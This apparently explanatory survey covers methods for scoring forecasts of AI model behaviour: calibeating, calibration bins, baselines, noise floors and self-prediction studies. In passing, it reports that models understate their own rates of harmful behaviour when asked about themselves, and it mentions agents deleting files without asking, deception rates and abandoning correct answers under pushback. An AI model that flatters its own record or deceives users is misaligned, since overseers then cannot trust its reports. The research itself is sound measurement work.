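With hindsight, the correction that worked for Timid also turns C into B. Foster and Hart show how to get nearly the same improvement while the forecasts are still coming in, and they call it calibeating: beating a forecaster's Brier score by the amount of that forecaster's miscalibration. For C, the procedure is:

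1. Wait for C to state a probability, say 95%.
2. Look up the earlier jobs on which C said 95%.
3. Forecast the share of those jobs in which the agent asked. If there are none, say anything, for instance 50%.
4. Record the outcome under "95%" and wait for C's next forecast.

If the first four jobs in C's 95% group turn out yes, yes, no, yes, the corrected forecasts for them are 50%, 100%, 100% and 67%, and the fifth is 75%. The early forecasts are erratic because the group's frequency isn't known in advance. Foster and Hart prove that on yes-or-no questions the corrected Brier score exceeds the original forecaster's average within-group variance by at most m(ln t + 1)/t, where m is now the number of different values the forecaster states. This variance, which they call the refinement score, equals uncertainty minus resolution, so lower is better. The bound holds for any sequence of outcomes,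 even one an adversary chose.

For C's two values and 100 jobs, the bound allows an excess of 0.112, so it doesn't guarantee an improvement on C. The corrected forecasts usually do much better than the bound, averaging 0.169 if the outcomes within each group arrive in random order, compared with 0.1825 for C and 0.15 for B. Over 1,000 jobs with the same frequencies, the bound guarantees 0.166 or better.

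The procedure uses C's stated numbers only to group jobs, so the labels "red job" and "blue job" would work just as well. The procedure can't add resolution, so applied to A it only converges to the 40% that A already states. It also needs repeated forecasts, because if a forecaster never gives the same number twice, every group contains a single job. Under the log score, it can also incur an infinite loss, as in the sequence above, where the third corrected forecast was 100% and the agent didn't ask. Foster and Hart's remedy is to start every group with a small positive count for each outcome.

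Two 2026 papers extend calibeating beyond the Brier and log scores. *Calibeating Made Simple* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) connects it to the standard online-learning problem of keeping regret low, where regret is the shortfall over time against the best single forecast chosen in hindsight. Running a separate low-regret algorithm for each value that C forecasts is enough to calibeat C, and Chen and colleagues prove that no method can do essentially better in the worst case. They also handle many forecasters at once, by correcting each one separately and then combining the results with an algorithm that learns how much weight to give each. Under the Brier and log scores, the extra total loss from having N forecasters grows only with the logarithm of N, whereas one of Foster and Hart's earlier bounds grew in proportion to N. A developer could therefore collect forecasts from a thousand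 models without the bad ones adding much to the total loss. *Calibeating for General Proper Losses* (Fichtl, Guzmán and Mehta, 2026) gives guarantees for a whole family of scores at once, with a version that covers the log score.

Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, ask whether success under the Brier score carries over to other proper scores. For calibration it does, as long as the score is bounded, which rules out the log score. For calibeating it does not, and they show this with ten events, five of which happen:

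| Forecaster | Stated probability | Events that happen |
|---|---|---|
| b | 20% on 5 events, 80% on 5 | 1 of 5, 4 of 5 |
| c | 0% on 2 events, 50% on 6, 100% on 2 | 0 of 2, 3 of 6, 2 of 2 |

Forecasts b and c are both perfectly calibrated. c has the better Brier score, 0.15 to 0.16. b has a very slightly better spherical score, 0.1754 to 0.1757 when shifted so that a perfect forecast scores zero. So there isn't always a single answer to which forecaster is more informative, even when both are calibrated. Neither forecast here is sufficient for the other, and Bröcker had expected the ranking in such cases to depend on the scoring rule.

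The example also shows that c missed information in b's forecasts. Of the six events that c put at 50%, all three that b put at 80% happened and none of the three that b put at 20% did. Foster and Hart's solution, which they call complete calibeating, is to be calibrated within every combination of the reference forecaster's value and one's own. A forecaster who does this scores at least as well as the reference under every bounded proper score, and a decision-maker who has this forecaster's forecasts can ignore the reference's.

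The simple look-up procedure doesn't achieve that, because it works for scores that change smoothly with the forecast but not for every bounded score. In Foster and Hart's counterexample, an event alternates no, yes, no, yes, and the reference forecaster always says the same thing, so the procedure forecasts the running average of past outcomes. That average is 50% before every "no" and below 50% before every "yes", so a user who acts whenever the forecast is at least 50% is wrong every time. Real agents are unlikely to behave this way, but the case is a warning to anyone whose decision depends on a sharp threshold near the base rate.

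### Sharpness subject to calibration

Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, propose choosing among forecasters by maximizing sharpness subject to calibration. For yes-or-no questions, the split of the Brier score shows why this makes sense. If every stated probability fₖ equals the observed frequency oₖ, the miscalibration term is zero and resolution equals the variance of the stated probabilities. The Brier score is then the average of f(1 − f), which shrinks as forecasts move toward 0% and 100%, so calibrated forecasters who are sharper in this sense score better.

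Without the condition, the rule rewards bluffing. C's forecasts are sharper than B's. If 95% and 5% were accurate, C's Brier score would be 0.0475, the average of f(1 − f), but C scores 0.1825. Bluffer's method of assigning 95% and 5% at random would score 0.4525 if the agent asked in 40% of the cases in each half.

Gneiting and colleagues mainly studied forecasts of quantities, such as wind speed or, in our setting, the number of files an agent will delete. They compared four forecasters over 10,000 simulated rounds. In each round, the computer drew a number μ from a bell curve centered on zero, then drew the outcome from a bell curve centered on μ, both with variance 1. The ideal forecaster sees μ and states the correct curve. The climatological forecaster ignores μ and states the overall distribution of outcomes. The unfocused forecaster sees μ but mixes in a second curve, shifted up or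 down by one unit at random. Hamill's forecaster, named after the meteorologist who devised the example, assigns each forecast at random to one of three students, one who aims too high, one who aims too low, and one who states too wide a curve.

| Forecaster | Outcomes inside the stated 90% interval | Average width of that interval | Continuous ranked probability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 90.0% | 3.29 | 0.56 |
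| Hamill's | 89.5% | 3.62 | 0.61 |
| Unfocused | 90.1% | 3.68 | 0.63 |
| Climatological | 90.7% | 4.65 | 0.78 |

The standard check at the time was whether the outcomes' positions within their forecast distributions were spread evenly from 0 to 1. All four forecasters pass this check, even though every forecast by Hamill's students is wrong. Ranking the forecasters by interval width or by the proper score gives the order shown.

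The paper also conjectures that maximizing sharpness subject to calibration is equivalent to finding the ideal forecast. The conjecture is deliberately loose, because whether it holds depends on how strict the calibration requirement is. The paper constructs forecasters who satisfy one of the weaker definitions of calibration but are sharper than the ideal forecaster, so a grader who checks only a weak definition could choose a worse forecast because it is sharper.

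I think the bigger practical difficulty is that the rule treats calibration as pass-or-fail. Taken literally, it picks A over C. No finite record is perfectly calibrated, so someone must also decide how much miscalibration to tolerate. A proper score weighs miscalibration against informativeness automatically. Gneiting and colleagues use proper scores to rank forecasters and keep the separate checks of calibration and sharpness for diagnosis.

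### Choosing the groups

A, B and C were easy to grade because each used only one or two values. A forecaster who says 61.3% on one job and 64.8% on the next rarely repeats a value, so the grader has to group similar forecasts. Graders usually divide the range from 0% to 100% into bins of equal width and compare the average forecast in each bin with how often the event happened.

The calibration error can depend heavily on the number of bins. Suppose forecaster D sorts the jobs as B does but forecasts 45% and 35%. With ten bins, the two values fall into different bins, each 25 points off, and the calibration error is 0.25. With three bins, both values fall into the middle one, and the calibration error is zero because the average forecast is 40% and the agent asked in 40% of the jobs.

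Very narrow bins cause the opposite problem. If B added a tiny, different amount to each forecast and every job got its own bin, each observed frequency would be either 0% or 100%. B's calibration error would be about 0.30, and its resolution would look perfect. Dimitriadis and colleagues show the same instability in rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, where plots of observed frequency against stated probability looked drastically different with 9, 10 and 11 bins.

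Their alternative, CORP, determines the bins from the data. It assumes only that the event does not become less frequent as the stated probability rises. The grader sorts the forecasts from lowest to highest and groups identical values. Whenever the event is less frequent in one group than in the group before it, the grader merges the two, and repeats this until the frequencies never fall from one group to the next. Statisticians call the result isotonic regression and this way of computing it the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm.

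Suppose forecasts of 10%, 20%, 30%, 60%, 70% and 90% have the outcomes no, yes, no, no, yes and yes. The "yes" at 20% comes before a "no" at 30%, so those two merge into a group with a frequency of 50%. The "no" at 60% counts as a frequency of 0%, which is below 50%, so it joins the group and brings its frequency down to 33%. The recalibrated forecasts are then 0%, 33%, 33%, 33%, 100% and 100%. This method doesn't require choosing a number of bins.

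CORP then computes three average scores, using any proper scoring rule: one for the original forecasts, one for the recalibrated forecasts, and one for a constant forecast of the overall frequency. Miscalibration is the original score minus the recalibrated score. Resolution, which Dimitriadis and colleagues call discrimination, is the constant forecast's score minus the recalibrated score. Neither can be negative, and the original score equals miscalibration minus resolution plus the constant forecast's score. For the Brier score, these terms match the formula above whenever the forecaster uses discrete values and the observed frequencies already rise with those values.

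The European weather center's rain forecasts for Niamey, which combine 52 runs of a physical model, are a real example of C's fault. Their Brier score was 0.266, worse than the 0.244 a constant forecast would have scored. The split shows that they were still informative, which the total score alone does not. Their discrimination was 0.044, better than the 0.032 of a reference forecast built from past weather records, but a miscalibration term of 0.066 more than canceled that advantage. A purely statistical method did best on both parts and scored 0.206.

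CORP fits its frequencies to the same outcomes it uses to score the forecasts, so with few cases, chance differences inflate both miscalibration and discrimination. The six forecasts above get a discrimination of 0.139 out of a possible 0.25, but six cases are too few to make that figure reliable. Dimitriadis and colleagues partly address this by simulating how far a calibrated forecaster's curve would stray by chance and drawing that range on the plot. The range matters for Niamey, which has only 86 forecasts. CORP also gives no credit for forecasts that rank cases in reverse order. Someone who said 10% on B's 70% jobs and 70% on B's 10% jobs would get zero discrimination, although a reader who knew to reverse the forecasts would find them as useful as B's.

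The simulated range also assumes that the cases are independent, or at least interchangeable, but runs of an AI agent often aren't. If 100 jobs are 20 variations on each of five tasks, the agent may behave similarly within each task, in which case the record provides far less evidence about the forecaster than 100 unrelated jobs would.

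## Turning model behavior into questions that can be scored

A forecaster can get a good score simply because the questions were easy. Chan's *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* proposes testing how well people understand a new AI system by having them predict the results of evaluations before anyone runs them. How much this test reveals depends on which results they have to predict.

### How the question can make a forecast cheap

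Suppose a coding agent that tidies folders asks about doubtful files in 50% of jobs, archives them in 45% and deletes them in 5%. One forecaster knows these probabilities. Another predicts 20% asking, 75% archiving and 5% deleting. If the question is whether the agent will be "helpful", and the grader counts everything except deletion as helpful, both forecasters say 95% and get the same score on every job. If the three outcomes are scored separately, the second forecaster scores 0.33 bits worse per job on average. Merging outcomes can never widen the expected log-score gap between a forecast and the true probabilities, and here it removes the gap. A coarse question is still the right one for a user who cares only about deletions, but "helpful" is vague enough that a grader can apply it to whatever the agent did.

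Forecasters can also score well without insight when base rates are lopsided. Always stating the correct base rate gives an expected Brier score of 0.25 when that rate is 50%, but only 0.0475 when it is 5%. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) illustrates how this distorts an average with a hypothetical test of 50 questions at a base rate of 50% and 50 at 5%. A forecaster who predicts the 5% questions perfectly but states 50% on the rest averages 0.125. Another who knows only the base rate for the 5% questions but scores 0.15 on the rest averages about 0.10. The second forecaster gets the better score, even though the first would be more useful if the rare events were file deletions.

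This happens with real agents too. *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) studied runs of a software-repair agent, SWE-agent, 84.3% of which failed. The paper's monitor for spotting failing runs early scored 0.904 on F1, which combines the share of flags that were right with the share of failures flagged (higher is better). Flagging every run would have scored 0.914. The monitor's features still carried some information, since they ranked a failing run as riskier than a passing one 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

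A forecaster who can choose which questions to answer can score better by choosing those with lopsided odds. Suppose half the questions have even odds and the other half concern events with a 2% chance. Someone who answers only the second half, always with "2%", gets a Brier score of 0.02, while someone who answers everything with the correct base rates gets 0.135. Graders can prevent this by fixing the list of questions and assigning a default forecast to any that a forecaster skips. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that ForecastBench, a benchmark of general forecasting skill, uses 50% as the default. The base rate would be fairer, since 50% is a very poor forecast for a rare event.

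Question writers can also bias a test. Paleka and colleagues looked at yes-or-no questions that researchers had generated from news articles after the events, and found that even weak classifiers could answer over 80% of them correctly. News articles mostly report things that happened. Questions written by searching an agent's logs for interesting incidents will have the same problem.

### Types of outcome

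The simplest outcome is a choice from a list, such as which of four tools an agent will use. A uniform forecast over K options has a Brier score of 1 − 1/K on the 0-to-2 scale, as *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) notes, and a log score of log₂ K. A Brier score of 0.75 is therefore no better than a uniform forecast when there are four options, but it is better when there are ten, where a uniform forecast scores 0.9. The list should include an "anything else" option, because agents do things that nobody thought to list.

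Other questions concern a property of the answer. In *Forecasting Brand Mentions in LLM Answers*, Żatuchin (2026) forecast which brands Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro would name when asked to recommend business software. The study used 54 versions of nine basic questions, in three languages and for two countries, and tracked four brands per question. A brand counted as mentioned if its name or a listed alias appeared anywhere in the answer, even in a negative remark. A human coder agreed with 298 of 300 sampled labels.

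Grading errors matter more when the behavior is rare. If a grader wrongly flags 1% of runs without the behavior, it will flag about 11 runs in 1,000 when the behavior occurs in only 1. A forecaster who wants a good score should then predict 1.1%, which means predicting the grader's errors as well as the model's behavior.

Graders have to group free text by meaning, since a model rarely writes the same paragraph twice. Levy and colleagues use fixed text patterns to extract the final answer from each run, and count two runs as the same if their extracted answers match. They drop runs with no recognizable answer, so their forecasts cover only what the model answers when it gives a recognizable one. How broadly a grader groups the answers matters as much as how well anyone forecasts them. If a grader counts "Paris", "Paris, France" and "the French capital" as three answers, the model looks erratic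 even though it gave the same answer each time.

For a rate, the outcome is a count, such as the number of conversations out of 100,000 in which the model deceives the user. Grading these forecasts requires different formulas, given below.

A forecaster who predicts an agent's next action correctly 90% of the time will get 20 actions in a row right only 12% of the time (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12), if the errors are independent. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses the same formula for the chance that a model completes a long task when each step succeeds with a fixed probability, but finds that real models' accuracy changes during the task and that they sometimes correct their mistakes. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, calls independent errors "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law" and reports that runs tend either to go well or to fail badly.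 Forecasts written before a run starts can also fail together, because an unexpected action at step 3 may make every later forecast irrelevant.

Forecasting each action in light of the actions and results so far avoids this, and the log scores still add up. Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Behavior Maps*, state the rule behind this for comparing two agents, and it works equally well for a target and a forecast. If the target chooses its next action with probabilities π(· | h) after history h, and the forecaster states f(· | h), the expected extra loss over the whole run is

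E Σₜ KL(π(· | hₜ) ‖ f(· | hₜ)),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and the average runs over the histories that the target itself produces. A forecaster who is good only on histories the target never reaches gets no credit. Any randomness in the environment, such as a failed network request, drops out of the comparison because the forecaster doesn't have to predict it.

Asking whether a forecaster got an entire sequence of actions right would reveal almost nothing about its skill. The best predictor in Cho and colleagues' tests had a log score of 0.69 bits per action on SWE-agent, or 13.7 bits over 20 actions, so even this predictor typically gives the exact sequence a probability of about 1 in 13,500.

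### Rerunning the target

An AI model can answer the same prompt many times with no memory of its earlier attempts, which people can't do, as Wang (2025) points out in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. Researchers can therefore estimate the target model's actual probabilities and work out how good any forecast could have been. Election forecasters can't do this because each election happens only once, so they never learn whether the winner had a 55% or a 95% chance.

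Suppose an agent with a particular prompt asks before deleting files in 70% of runs and deletes them without asking in the other 30%. The best possible forecast of a single run has an expected accuracy of 70%, an expected log score of 0.881 bits and an expected Brier score of 0.21. This limit on how well anyone can predict a run is called the noise floor.

Estimating the floor precisely takes many runs. With ten reruns, the standard error of the estimated rate is √(0.7 × 0.3/10) = 0.145, so an observed rate of 50% or 90% would not be unusual. Cutting the standard error to 0.05 takes 84 runs. Small samples also make the agent look more predictable than it is. The entropy calculated from ten runs of this agent averages 0.80 bits instead of the true 0.881, so a grader who used 0.80 as the floor would count some of the agent's randomness as forecaster error. For the Brier score, multiplying p̂(1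 − p̂) by n/(n − 1), where p̂ is the observed rate in n runs, corrects this bias exactly.

Levy and colleagues, who also use ten runs, avoid the related error of counting a run as a match for itself. Their label for how often a run's answer would recur is the share of the other nine runs that gave the same answer. If seven of the ten runs give the same answer, the label for each of those seven is 6/9, or 67%.

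Their counterfactual sensitivity labels, which record the relative drop in an answer's frequency when text is cut from the prompt, are less well protected against noise. The researchers set negative values to zero and keep only prompts where the answer appeared in at least 70% of the original runs. If an answer's true rate is 70% and the cut text has no effect, chance differences between two sets of ten runs still give that text an average score of 0.14, because increases count as zero instead of offsetting the decreases. The problem mostly disappears for answers that the model gives nearly every time.

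Lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks words, can remove the noise, but it also changes the behavior being measured. For example, an agent that chooses between two one-word commands with probabilities of 70% and 30% would pick the first every time at a temperature of zero. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore advises against lowering the temperature unless the researcher wants to study the model's behavior at that lower temperature.

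Rerunning the same prompts also reduces the variance of an average score less than adding new prompts does. In one of Miller's examples, the model's success rates on different prompts are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. Even unlimited reruns then remove only two thirds of the variance in the average score, because the rest comes from the choice of prompts. With 1,000 runs in total, running 1,000 prompts once each gives an average with a quarter of the variance of running 100 prompts ten times each. Reruns are worthwhile when the question is about the rate on a single prompt, or when the grader needs the noise floor.

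### Baselines and skill scores

A raw loss is hard to interpret without knowing what an uninformed forecaster would have scored on the same questions. The skill score puts the two together:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's average loss)/(baseline's average loss).

A skill score of 0 means the forecaster does no better than the baseline, and a negative score means it does worse. A score of 1 would require zero loss, which is impossible if the target acts at random. On the 70/30 agent, a perfect forecaster's skill against a constant 50% is only 16% under the Brier score, because its expected loss of 0.21 isn't much below the baseline's 0.25. When reruns have established the noise floor, a better measure is the share of removable loss that the forecaster removes: (baseline − forecaster)/(baseline − floor). Normalized simulatability gain, a measure for grading explanations, rescales improvements in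 a similar way.

The same forecasts can look impressive or ordinary depending on the baseline, as the table shows for two sets of forecasts. In the first, Żatuchin predicted brand mentions from how often the brand had appeared in six earlier answers to the same question, keeping every forecast between 5% and 95%. The second comes from Cho and colleagues' best predictor of SWE-agent's next action.

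| Forecasts and their loss | Baseline | Baseline's loss | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brand mentions, Brier 0.026 | constant 50% | 0.250 | 90% |
| | overall frequency of mentions | 0.235 | 89% |
| | each brand's own frequency | 0.105 | 75% |
| Next action, 0.69 bits | uniform over 24 actions | 4.59 | 85% |
| | overall frequency of each action | 2.85 | 76% |
| | frequency after the previous action | 1.07 | 36% |

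Most of the apparent skill at predicting SWE-agent's actions comes from knowing which actions usually follow which others, and a simple table of counts can capture this.

For the brand mentions, the noise floor is a more useful comparison. Each wave of the study asked every question three times. In the wave behind the table, the three answers disagreed about a brand in only 14 of the 216 combinations of question and brand. With the correction for small samples, that gives a floor of about 0.022. Counting past mentions for each question therefore removed 98% of the avoidable loss in the overall-frequency baseline. Gemini's recommendations are so repetitive that a more sophisticated forecaster could hardly do better on this test, and Żatuchin recommends the per-question count as the baseline for future methods.

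A uniform baseline is the easiest to beat, so readers should be suspicious of results measured against it. *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems* (2026) used a language model's prior knowledge to forecast AI systems' results on hidden benchmarks. Its forecasts had a Brier score of 0.199 on 39 cases, against 0.250 for always forecasting 50%, which is a skill of 20%. They beat that baseline in 33 of the cases. But if the systems had succeeded on 73% of the questions, or on 27%, someone who knew only that rate could have forecast it for every question and scored about the same.

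The overall frequency is a better default. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) compares models with the base rate in each group of questions to test whether they improve on a forecast that ignores the content of individual questions. For accuracy, the corresponding baseline is to always give the most common answer. This baseline already reaches the noise floor on the 70/30 agent, so accuracy can't show any further skill.

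When the target is a new version of an existing model, the previous version's rate is often a hard baseline to beat because many behaviors barely change between releases. OpenAI's deployment simulation did not beat this baseline's average log score for GPT-5.4. A forecaster who beats it has predicted something about the change between versions, which is usually what a developer wants to know before a release.

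Finally, some forecasters can see other people's forecasts. On half of its questions, ForecastBench shows participants a prediction market's price, which amounts to the crowd's probability. Dominus calculated that a participant who copied this price would score 70.9 on the site's index, where higher is better and always answering 50% scores 50. ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so even with the price they did worse than if they had copied it. About three quarters of the leaderboard's 273 entries scored no higher than copying would. Paleka and colleagues suggest openly giving forecasters the crowd's probability and grading only their improvement on it. The same method would suit forecasts of an AI model's behavior when the developer has already published a figure for it.

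### Scoring a forecast of a rate

Suppose a forecaster states the rate p at which a behavior will occur, and it then occurs in K of N conversations. Williams and colleagues use two measures for this. The binomial log score treats each conversation as a separate yes-or-no event:

loss = −K ln p − (N − K) ln(1 − p).

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, which equals 1.44 bits. The symmetric multiplicative error is the larger of p/r and r/p, where r is the observed rate. It is easier to interpret because a value of 2 means the forecast was too high or too low by a factor of two.

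The log score penalizes an overestimate more than an underestimate when both are wrong by the same factor, which matters to a developer who worries most about underestimates. Suppose a behavior occurs in 20 of 100,000 conversations, exactly as many as the true rate predicts. Forecasts of 10 and 40 both have a symmetric error of 2. When the behavior is rare and occurs K times, forecasting m occurrences adds about K ln(K/m) + m − K nats to the penalty for forecasting the true rate. The forecast of 10 therefore adds 3.9 nats and the forecast of 40 adds 6.1, because the higher forecast is off by 20 events and the lower one by only 10. When two forecasts are off by the same number of events, the underestimate is penalized more. A forecast of 30, which is also off by 10, adds only 1.9 nats.

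The two measures also weight behaviors differently when a study averages over many of them. A forecast that is 10% too high for a behavior with 2,000 events loses 9.4 nats, more than either forecast above, although its symmetric error is only 1.1. The average log score therefore depends mostly on common behaviors, while the average symmetric error counts every behavior equally, including those with so few events that the observed rate is mostly luck.

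If a test run finds no instances of a behavior, a forecast of zero makes both measures infinite if one later occurs. Williams and colleagues use Jeffreys smoothing, which replaces K/N, the rate of K events in N conversations, with (K + ½)/(N + 1). Zero events in 100,000 conversations then become a rate of about 0.5 per 100,000. If three events occur in another 100,000 conversations, the smoothed rate is about 3.5 per 100,000 and the symmetric error is 3.5/0.5, or 7.

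But smoothing makes the result depend on sample size. Suppose the test covered 10,000 conversations and the later check covered 100,000, with no events in either. The smoothed rates are 5 and 0.5 per 100,000, so the forecast appears to be off by a factor of ten. Williams and colleagues smooth the observed rates only for the symmetric error. Their significance tests use the log score with the raw counts, which avoids this problem.

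### Is the difference real?

Two forecasters should answer the same questions about the same runs, and the grader should analyze the difference in their losses on each question. When the agent does something bizarre in a run, both forecasters' losses rise, and taking the difference cancels much of that shared increase. Wang demonstrates the benefit by comparing two models on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. If each model takes the test once and the analyst compares only their averages, the difference must be about 11 percentage points to be statistically significant. Pairing the results by problem lowers that threshold to 8 points, and also averaging over reruns lowers it to between 2 and 4.

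When there are few questions, an exact sign-flip test avoids having to assume a normal distribution. Williams and colleagues chose it in advance for comparing forecasts across categories of misbehavior. If two forecasters are equally good, the difference in their losses on any category could just as easily have had the opposite sign. The analyst therefore tries every combination of signs, and the p-value is the fraction of combinations in which the average difference favors the new method at least as strongly as the observed average does. Twenty categories give 1,048,576 combinations, but nine give only 512, so with nine the smallest possible one-sided p-value is about 0.002, however large the new method's advantage.

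When questions are related, Miller corrects the standard error by adding the products of deviations within each group of related questions to the usual variance:

SE² = SE²(naive) + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄),

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different questions i and j from the same group, and s is the score on a question, or the difference between two forecasters' losses. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the corrected standard error was three times the naive one. For 100 tidying jobs that are really 20 variations on each of five tasks, it could be up to 4.5 times as large. Żatuchin's 648 labels per wave come from 162 answers to only nine basic questions, so the study resamples those nine as whole groups. An early comparison with the brand-frequency baseline still came out clearly, with an improvement of 0.053 in Brier score and a 95% interval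 from 0.025 to 0.086, though nine groups are few for this method.

If 527 forecasters were all exactly as accurate as the market, about 13 would still appear significantly better by chance at the 2.5% level. Dominus tested 527 ForecastBench entries against the market price on the day the forecasts were due, which was slightly more accurate than the price participants saw. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better.

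One lucky guess can also raise a forecaster's score on many questions at once. Paleka and colleagues describe how a contestant can improve the odds of winning by picking one uncertain outcome, such as who will win an election, and answering every related question as if it were settled. For AI behavior, the guess might be that a new model is more cautious than the last one. If that is right, a forecaster who assumed it may score very well on 500 questions about permissions, refusals and deletions. Because all 500 answers depend on one guess about one model, telling skill from luck requires forecasts for several models.

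## How well models predict their own behavior

A model that predicts its own behavior accurately may be drawing on whatever inside it produces that behavior, or on the many descriptions of AI assistants' behavior in its training data. A study of self-prediction therefore has to show that a model predicts itself better than another forecaster with the same information does.

### Training a model to predict its own answers

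Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, built the test that much of the later work copies or criticizes. They give the model an ordinary prompt, such as a request to continue the sentence "Near the summits of Mount", and record its response. In a separate conversation, they ask the model what the second character of its response to that prompt would be. If the model wrote "Fuji", the correct forecast is "u".

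The questions were about a property of the answer because a model could "predict" the whole answer by ignoring the hypothetical wording and answering the prompt. Other questions were whether a number would be even or odd, or whether the model would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. The model had to reply without writing out any reasoning.

Before extra training, the models predicted their own behavior about as well as a forecaster who always gives the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned them (trained them further) on 30,000 examples, each pairing a hypothetical question with the correct property of the model's own answer. On six new sets of prompts that tested the same kinds of property, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

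That improvement alone doesn't show self-knowledge, because the training examples would teach any forecaster something about GPT-4o. So the researchers also trained a second model on the same number and mix of examples about the model being predicted. They did this for several pairs, including GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, with each model in a pair trained to predict the other.

| Target | Accuracy of the target itself | Accuracy of the cross-trained rival |
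|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Before training, GPT-4o scored 32.6%, only slightly above the baseline of always guessing the most common answer, and the Llama rival beat that baseline by just a few points. Although GPT-4o was generally the more capable model, it predicted Llama much worse than Llama predicted itself. GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama stopped improving after about 10,000 examples, so more data didn't close the gap. GPT-3.5, the oldest model, predicted itself only 0.8 points better than its rivals predicted it.

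The researchers also compared the models' forecasts with the actual probabilities of their answers. When asked for an animal, a model might say "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, so an ideal forecast for the second letter is 70% "a" and 30% "e". On a task of continuing lists of animals, self-prediction training cut Llama's average error from 23.0 to 8.7, while cross-prediction training cut it only to 21.3. This is surprising because the training examples contained only the most likely answer. Llama's gains were smaller on other properties. Binder and colleagues call this comparison a measure of calibration, but it also rewards resolution, because their curves group cases by how often the target gave an answer, and a forecaster who always stated the overall frequency would fail.

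The researchers then took the GPT-4o model they had trained to predict its own behavior and fine-tuned it again on 1,000 answers written by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no hypothetical questions included. On new prompts where GPT-4o's behavior had changed, its predictions matched the new behavior 35.4% of the time and the old behavior 21.7% of the time. If the model had been relying on memorized facts about itself, it should have kept predicting the old behavior. However, the experiment did not compare its predictions with those of another model trained on the same 1,000 answers.

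The models could not beat the most-common-answer baseline when asked to predict the sentiment of a movie review they would write, the name of their story's main character, or the length of their response. Binder and colleagues suspect that a model predicts its behavior by simulating it, first working out "Fuji" internally, then extracting the letter. That would explain these failures, because a model can't work through a whole review before writing its first word. The training also did not consistently improve performance on most other tests of self-knowledge or on tasks that required a model to coordinate with copies of itself.

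On one question that matters for safety, Llama had no advantage over GPT-4o in predicting its own behavior. When asked whether Llama would change its answer if a user pushed back, Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%.

### What newer models do

GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 are now several generations old. Blandfort and Pawar tested newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on a harder and more useful kind of question. Each model predicts a rate rather than its answer to a single prompt, such as how often it will abandon a correct answer under pushback in each of many school subjects. They then correlate the predicted rates with the measured ones. A correlation of 1 means the two rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means the predictions don't indicate where the measured rates are higher or lower. The table gives averages over nine evaluations and twelve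 model versions.

| Source of the prediction | Correlation (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| The model, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, asked the same about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The model, given its own record on other cases | 0.19 |
| An outside analyst model, given the same record | 0.28 |
| The model, shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, shown them but asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
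| Other models' answers about themselves, averaged | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behavior, averaged | 0.53 |

A model predicts better when it is shown the exact questions, but not when it is asked about itself. Its answers about itself correlate almost as strongly with other models' behavior (0.25) as with its own (0.27). On the four evaluations that allowed a comparison, frontier models' self-reports were at most marginally better than smaller models' self-reports, although the uncertainty is too wide to rule out a modest gain.

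A low correlation would prove little if all models behaved alike, because a model would have nothing specific to itself to predict. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4% of the reliable variation in one test of ability is specific to a model, compared with up to 97% in tests of customer-service agents. On two such agent tests, models shown the questions predicted their own behavior with correlations of 0.11 and 0.22, while averaging other models' answers about themselves gave 0.24 and 0.21. The models saw only the opening of each job, so these results also depend on how hard it is to foresee a long interaction.

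Asking a model about "you" changes the level of its forecast. When a high rate would be harmful, models shown only a description put their own rate 15 percentage points lower than that of AI agents in general. A user who wants a forecast from a coding agent is therefore better off asking what a capable agent would do with this folder than what "you" would do. The answers rank the risks at least as well and give a less flattering estimate of their size.

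Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned four models on records of their own behavior. This improved the kind of self-prediction each model was trained on, but it also changed the behavior. Suppose an agent asks before deleting in 40% of jobs, and its developer trains it to report that rate. If the training raises the actual rate to 55%, the agent's report of 40% is out of date. Repeating the process might eventually make the reported and actual rates match, but a single round doesn't guarantee it.

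These findings are compatible with those of Binder and colleagues. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that training can teach the network to report a property of its answer to a single prompt because it computes that answer in one pass, but no single pass contains a rate over hundreds of different situations. In their experiments too, training on single prompts improved single-prompt predictions but not predictions of rates.

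### Privileged access or similarity?

Binder and colleagues conclude that a model has privileged access to itself, meaning information about its own workings that an outsider can't get from the same behavioral data. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, object that the other models used for comparison were very different from the model they were predicting. Models that resemble each other predict each other better, so a model could predict itself best simply because it is most similar to itself.

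Researchers tested whether 21 open models could inspect their own knowledge of language without any fine-tuning. A language model assigns a probability to every sentence, so researchers can directly measure which of two sentences it gives a higher probability. They can also ask it which sentence is better English. If models can inspect their own knowledge, a model's answers should match its own probabilities more closely than they match the probabilities of a near-identical model. The 21 models included pairs that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training.

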